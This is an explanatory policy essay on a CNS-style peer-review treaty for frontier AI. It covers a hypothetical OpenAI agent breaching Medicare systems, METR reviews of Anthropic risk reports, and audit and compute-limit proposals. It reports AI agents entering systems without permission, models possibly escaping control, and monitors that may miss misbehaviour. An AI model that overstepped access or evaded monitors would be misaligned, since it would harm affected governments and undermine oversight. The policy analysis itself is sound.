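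Suppose, for the rest of this example, that both countries belonged to the AI treaty sketched above, and that it followed the CNS calendar, with the next review meeting in April 2029. The US report would be due in late August 2028, more than two years after the breach. Under Article 19 it should describe the incident, what caused it and what OpenAI changed. It should also state whether any American regulator was responsible for the agent, when officials found out about the breach, and whether the law required anyone to warn Australia.

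Australia would have until early December to send written questions, such as:

- When did OpenAI discover the breach, and when did it tell the US government?
- What had the company's assessment before release concluded about the agent entering systems without permission?
- Has anyone independent checked whether the agent entered other governments' systems?
- Which changes did a regulator order, and how did it test them?
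- How quickly must an American developer now report a similar case to the country affected?

The United States would have to answer by early March 2029. If the two countries were in different groups, Australia could still join the discussion of the US report because it had sent substantive questions. Australia already has this standing in nuclear safety. The OECD NEA lists both countries as CNS parties, and Australia questions other countries about their reactors even though it has no nuclear power plant.

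The group might record a Challenge for the United States to ensure that developers promptly notify foreign governments when an agent enters their systems. It might add a Suggestion that the United States set a legal deadline for notification. If American regulators had introduced an effective new way to detect such breaches, reviewers could list it as a Good Practice. But the United States would have to agree to each finding. It could, for example, accept the Challenge but block the Suggestion to avoid promising new legislation.

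The Australian public would learn little, because the country review report would be confidential and the published summary might mention only that some parties had discussed incidents involving AI agents. Australia would receive no compensation and could not send inspectors to OpenAI. The main gain would be that the US government, not just the company, would have to explain how it supervised the agent and then report in the next cycle on whatever it had agreed to fix.

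### Reporting schemes that already exist

Parts of this arrangement already exist. Under the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries launched in 2023, AI companies can report on how they follow a voluntary code of conduct. They answer a standard questionnaire about topics such as how they identify risks, protect their systems and manage incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, so the reports are more open than a CNS country review. But companies choose whether to take part, and governments do not have to answer for the companies. In the Medicare case, OpenAI might describe its incident procedures in a report, but it would not have to explain what American regulators did.

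The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is closer to the CNS in legal form. It is a treaty, and Article 24 requires each party to report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference decides the format and process for the reports, so it could probably introduce written questions and country groups without amending the treaty, just as the CNS parties revise their guidelines.

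Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, governments report on what they have done to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies and companies use AI. Their reports could cover the privacy of Medicare patients, but the treaty was not designed to examine whether a developer can control its most capable models. It leaves out national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The United States and Australia took part in the negotiations, but China did not, so the convention lacks the broad membership that makes CNS reviews useful.

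Britain has proposed something broader in membership but so far much less definite. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The G20 includes the United States, China and Australia, so an incident-reporting commitment could apply directly to a case like the Medicare breach. Independent checks could also go further than the CNS, depending on who carried them out and whether governments could refuse them.

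Britain has little time to settle such details. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on Politico's coverage, describes a very tight timetable, American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. If the Compact became a CNS-style treaty, reviewers of Britain's first national report could start by asking which law gave the British regulator the power to stop an unsafe release.

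## Whether peer pressure would be enough for AI

A CNS-style treaty would make frontier AI much safer only if six things were true:

1. States want one another's AI to be safe.
2. Written reports reveal the problems that matter.
3. Reviewers can judge what they read.
4. Criticism changes what governments do.
5. Governments can change what frontier developers do.
6. A three-year review cycle is fast enough.

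The parties could fix some weaknesses by changing the review procedure. Others would take a stronger treaty.

### A shared interest in safety

Governments have good reason to care about the safety of other countries' AI, since a model can do damage far from where it was developed. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts that governments at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 recognised that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic harm". If people lost control of a very capable system, the country that built it would suffer too.

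But governments also want their own AI to be ahead. A safety measure that delays a model could give a rival a commercial or military lead, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* warns that this competition could lead states to neglect safety. Each state may therefore want the others to be careful while it takes chances. De Wright described the same dilemma for reactors, but the reward for cheating is much larger with AI.

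Rivals can still cooperate if they fear the same catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A government that believed the risk was this high would be cautious even with little foreign criticism.

Most governments do not yet agree on how dangerous AI is, and some critics of nuclear analogies point to this difference. Wasil cites scholars who think states could create the IAEA only because they agreed on how serious the nuclear danger was. The atomic bombs of the Second World War had made that danger obvious, whereas experts still disagree about whether, when and how advanced AI might cause a global disaster. The CNS had a similar advantage, because governments negotiated it after Chernobyl. AI incidents so far, such as the Medicare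 breach, have not led to similar agreement. States do share an interest in safe AI, but they may not act on it until after a serious accident.

### What written reports leave out

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks its models pose. These reviews are a useful test of how much outsiders can learn from a developer's written account.

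*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. After reading the withheld examples, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

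Something similar happened with another section of the same report, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly said AI had sped up this work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

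A treaty could deal with this by giving reviewers the fuller version, since CNS reviews are already confidential. Good reviewers can learn a lot from documents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report using some non-public material and noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also judged the report's evidence inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

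However, METR doesn't compete with Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Under a peer-review treaty, the reviewers would include some of those developers' home governments. The United States would be very unlikely to show Chinese officials material that Anthropic withholds for this reason, and China would be just as careful with its own companies' secrets.

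Rival governments might accept a small international staff, sworn to secrecy, who could read everything and report only their conclusions. Anthropic is planning something similar for itself, and promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A treaty could make such access compulsory, but the treaty would then no longer rely on written reports alone.

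### Whether reviewers could judge what they read

Nuclear regulators can draw on decades of standards and operating experience when they question one another, but AI regulators would have much less. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests. Cotra also considers most company claims about this risk too imprecise to verify or disprove.

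Precise claims can be hard to interpret too. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures on how Anthropic supervises its AI agents. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, and its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system flags around 100,000 conversation records a week, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers. A government could put these numbers in a national report. But a low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot of misbehaviour, and a reviewer could not tell which without testing the monitor on agents known to misbehave.

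Even extensive access may not settle these questions. METR found that much of the confidential evidence on research speed had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's remained uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute has also said that its tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

Reviewers could assess institutions better, because they don't need a science of AI control to ask whether a regulator has enough technical staff or can legally stop a release. Much of the CNS review covers this kind of question. The reviews could also advance the science if governments published the evidence behind them. Cotra wants outside evaluators to publish their evidence so that companies can copy methods that work and other scientists can check the conclusions. The confidentiality of CNS reviews would hinder this.

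### When criticism moves a government

A simple condition shows when peer pressure makes a difference. It is an illustration, and so are all the numbers below. A state takes a precaution if

B + p × R > C + L

where B is the state's own safety benefit, p is the chance that other states expose its failure to take the precaution, and R is the cost to its reputation if they do. C is the direct cost of the precaution, and L is the ground the state loses to rivals.

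| | Reactor upgrade | Delaying a frontier model for safety work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own safety benefit (B) | 60 | 100 |
| Chance of exposure (p) | 50% | 20% |
| Reputational cost (R) | 40 | 50 |
| Direct cost (C) | 65 | 30 |
| Lost ground (L) | 5 | 150 |
| Benefit plus expected reputational cost | 80 | 110 |
| Total cost | 70 | 180 |
| Does the state act? | Yes | No |

Peer pressure changes the government's decision in the reactor case. Without it, the government would compare a benefit of 60 with a cost of 70 and leave the reactor as it was. For the frontier model, even certain exposure would raise the left side only to 150, which is still below 180. The safety benefit is larger than for the reactor, but the fear of falling behind outweighs it.

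Peer pressure may be less effective than the reactor example suggests. Repeated reviews did not get Japan to separate its regulator from the economy ministry before Fukushima, and countries with older reactors accepted the Vienna Declaration only because it did not bind them.

The condition treats the safety benefit, B, as fixed, but peer review can show a government that it has underestimated a danger to its own people. If officials raised their estimate of B from 100 to 175, they would delay the model even at a 20% chance of exposure. Persuading officials may therefore be more useful than embarrassing them, especially if the evidence comes from another country's near miss.

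States could also attach material penalties to bad conduct. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify whether countries meet international standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The paper also cites Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. In the example, though, if the chance of exposure is 20%, a penalty added to the reputational damage of 50 would have to exceed 350 to change the decision. At 80%, it would have to exceed only 50, so sanctions work much better when other states can detect bad conduct.

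### Governments and frontier developers

A government that accepts criticism still has to get a company to act on it. A nuclear plant can't be moved, and its operator needs a licence that the regulator can suspend. In AI, developers hold most of the technical knowledge and often decide what outsiders see. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic and colleagues' review or redact any part of it. It did neither, but a regulator could not do its job if the companies it oversees had those rights.

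Governments may also hesitate to restrict their own companies if foreign competitors would benefit. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

Still, governments have a strong way to influence developers through computing power. Frontier developers need thousands of specialised chips, which they often rent from cloud companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* covers proposals that would require these companies to identify their customers, report how much computing power each customer uses, and refuse service to unlicensed developers. A government that adopted such rules would not have to wait for a developer to volunteer information.

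Some developers may be willing to slow down anyway. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety after AI systems misbehaved. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause in frontier development. Companies worried about being overtaken might welcome a rule that also binds their competitors. But a company can abandon a voluntary slowdown whenever it likes, so the treaty's duty to pass national law would probably do more here than the review.

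### A three-year cycle

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" roughly means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how staff did them and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. According to IT之家, none of the measured work was fully autonomous. The exact share is uncertain because Claude did the rating, but only very large rating errors could explain the whole increase.

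The CNS calendar would be too slow for a change like this. A national report filed in February 2026 would have given the share as below 1%, and that figure would have been badly out of date when delegates met to discuss it seven and a half months later. They would then have waited three years for the next report.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months. If that continued for three years, the tasks would be 512 times as long.

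Dedicated reviewers also struggle to keep up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

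The slow review cycle is one of the easier problems to fix. Laws and regulators change slowly, so a full review every three years may be enough for them. States with frontier developers could send short updates every few months on research automation, incidents and new models, while other parties kept to the longer cycle. The treaty could also require an extraordinary meeting when a developer crosses an agreed warning threshold, without anyone having to gather a majority first. However, faster reporting would not make governments more candid, and a state could still report on time and leave out the worst examples.

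### Treaties with audits and limits

Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a stronger, conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers could use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model only if they satisfied outside auditors. Government safety institutes would test each model during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to make sure the developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would be effective only if both the United States and China took part.

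This proposal would give governments much better information than a national report, and a duty to act on it. Officials could check the monitor as well as read its statistics. International inspectors might also visit data centres and developers, and customs and financial records could help them trace chips. But the audits would depend on immature tests, and each state would remain responsible for enforcing a pause within its borders. A government determined to win a race could pressure its own institute to approve a model. Under the proposal, an international network of institutes would oversee the process, which would help if foreign institutes could see enough to challenge such an approval.

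Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, would go much further. Their proposed agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have ruled it out. People could keep using existing AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate AI chips, track new ones and monitor what their owners do with them.

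Inspectors would mainly have to establish how much computing power a developer had used, not whether a new model was safe, which removes much of the difficulty that Cotra describes. Verified limits would also address the fear of losing ground. If they cut the loss from falling behind from 150 to 20 in the example above, the total loss from delay would fall from 180 to 50. That is below the safety benefit of 100, so the state would act even without pressure on its reputation. It might still be tempted to cheat while its rivals held back, but verification reduces that temptation because the rivals would notice and could respond before it got far ahead.

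The agreement would have major drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, everyone would forgo useful new AI, and inspections might leak secrets. Because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same computing power, the agreement also restricts some research. Verifying compliance with those limits is harder than counting chips and would depend partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

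Wasil warns that inspection does not guarantee compliance. Iran secretly began an illegal nuclear programme although the IAEA was responsible for checking its compliance. After whistleblowers exposed the programme, inspectors established that Iran had broken its obligations, and sanctions brought it to negotiate. The resulting deal took effect in 2016, but the United States left it in 2018. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice, but when the treaty's organisation found Syria in violation, Russia blocked tougher measures in the UN Security Council. The United States later determined that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil concludes that enforcement depends heavily on the great powers.

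These cases are a serious problem for any AI agreement that needs American and Chinese support, but they are a weaker argument for peer review. In Iran and Syria, international bodies at least established that a government had broken the rules, which gave others a basis for acting. Under a CNS-style treaty, the same governments would have written their own reports and could have blocked critical findings. Wasil doesn't reject inspections either. He thinks an agreement can be worth having even if compliance later weakens, because it gives researchers more time to work on controlling advanced AI.

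### Whether a weak treaty should come first

States will probably join a weak treaty sooner than a strict one. Nearly every country with nuclear power joined the CNS, including several that later refused compulsory design rules. An AI version could start regular contact between American and Chinese regulators before either government was ready to admit inspectors. It could also give them practice in reporting incidents and settle basic terms that a later treaty would need.

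Some researchers think even this is premature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes arguments by Klein and Patrick and by Roberts and colleagues, who point to geopolitical rivalry, different national approaches to regulation, and the time it takes to negotiate and ratify treaties. They would rather strengthen existing organisations and use non-binding agreements, which could later lead to binding ones. A CNS-style treaty would face the same obstacles, since it would still have to be negotiated and ratified, and the CNS itself came into force ten years after Chernobyl.

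Scher and colleagues worry about the opposite danger. If governments wait, chips may spread to more places and AI may begin to improve itself quickly, which would make limits harder to verify. A weak treaty could add to the delay by letting governments claim they had dealt with the problem. The CNS gives this worry some support, because its parties have improved their review procedure many times but have never agreed to stricter duties.

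States could reduce this risk in the first treaty. Villalobos and Maas recommend that a framework convention on AI list its future protocols from the start, set timetables for negotiating them, and specify how states will verify compliance. The CNS has no such provision. An AI treaty could begin with national reports and incident notification, and commit the parties to negotiate audits and limits on computing by a fixed date. Governments could still refuse to agree, but they would have to do so openly.
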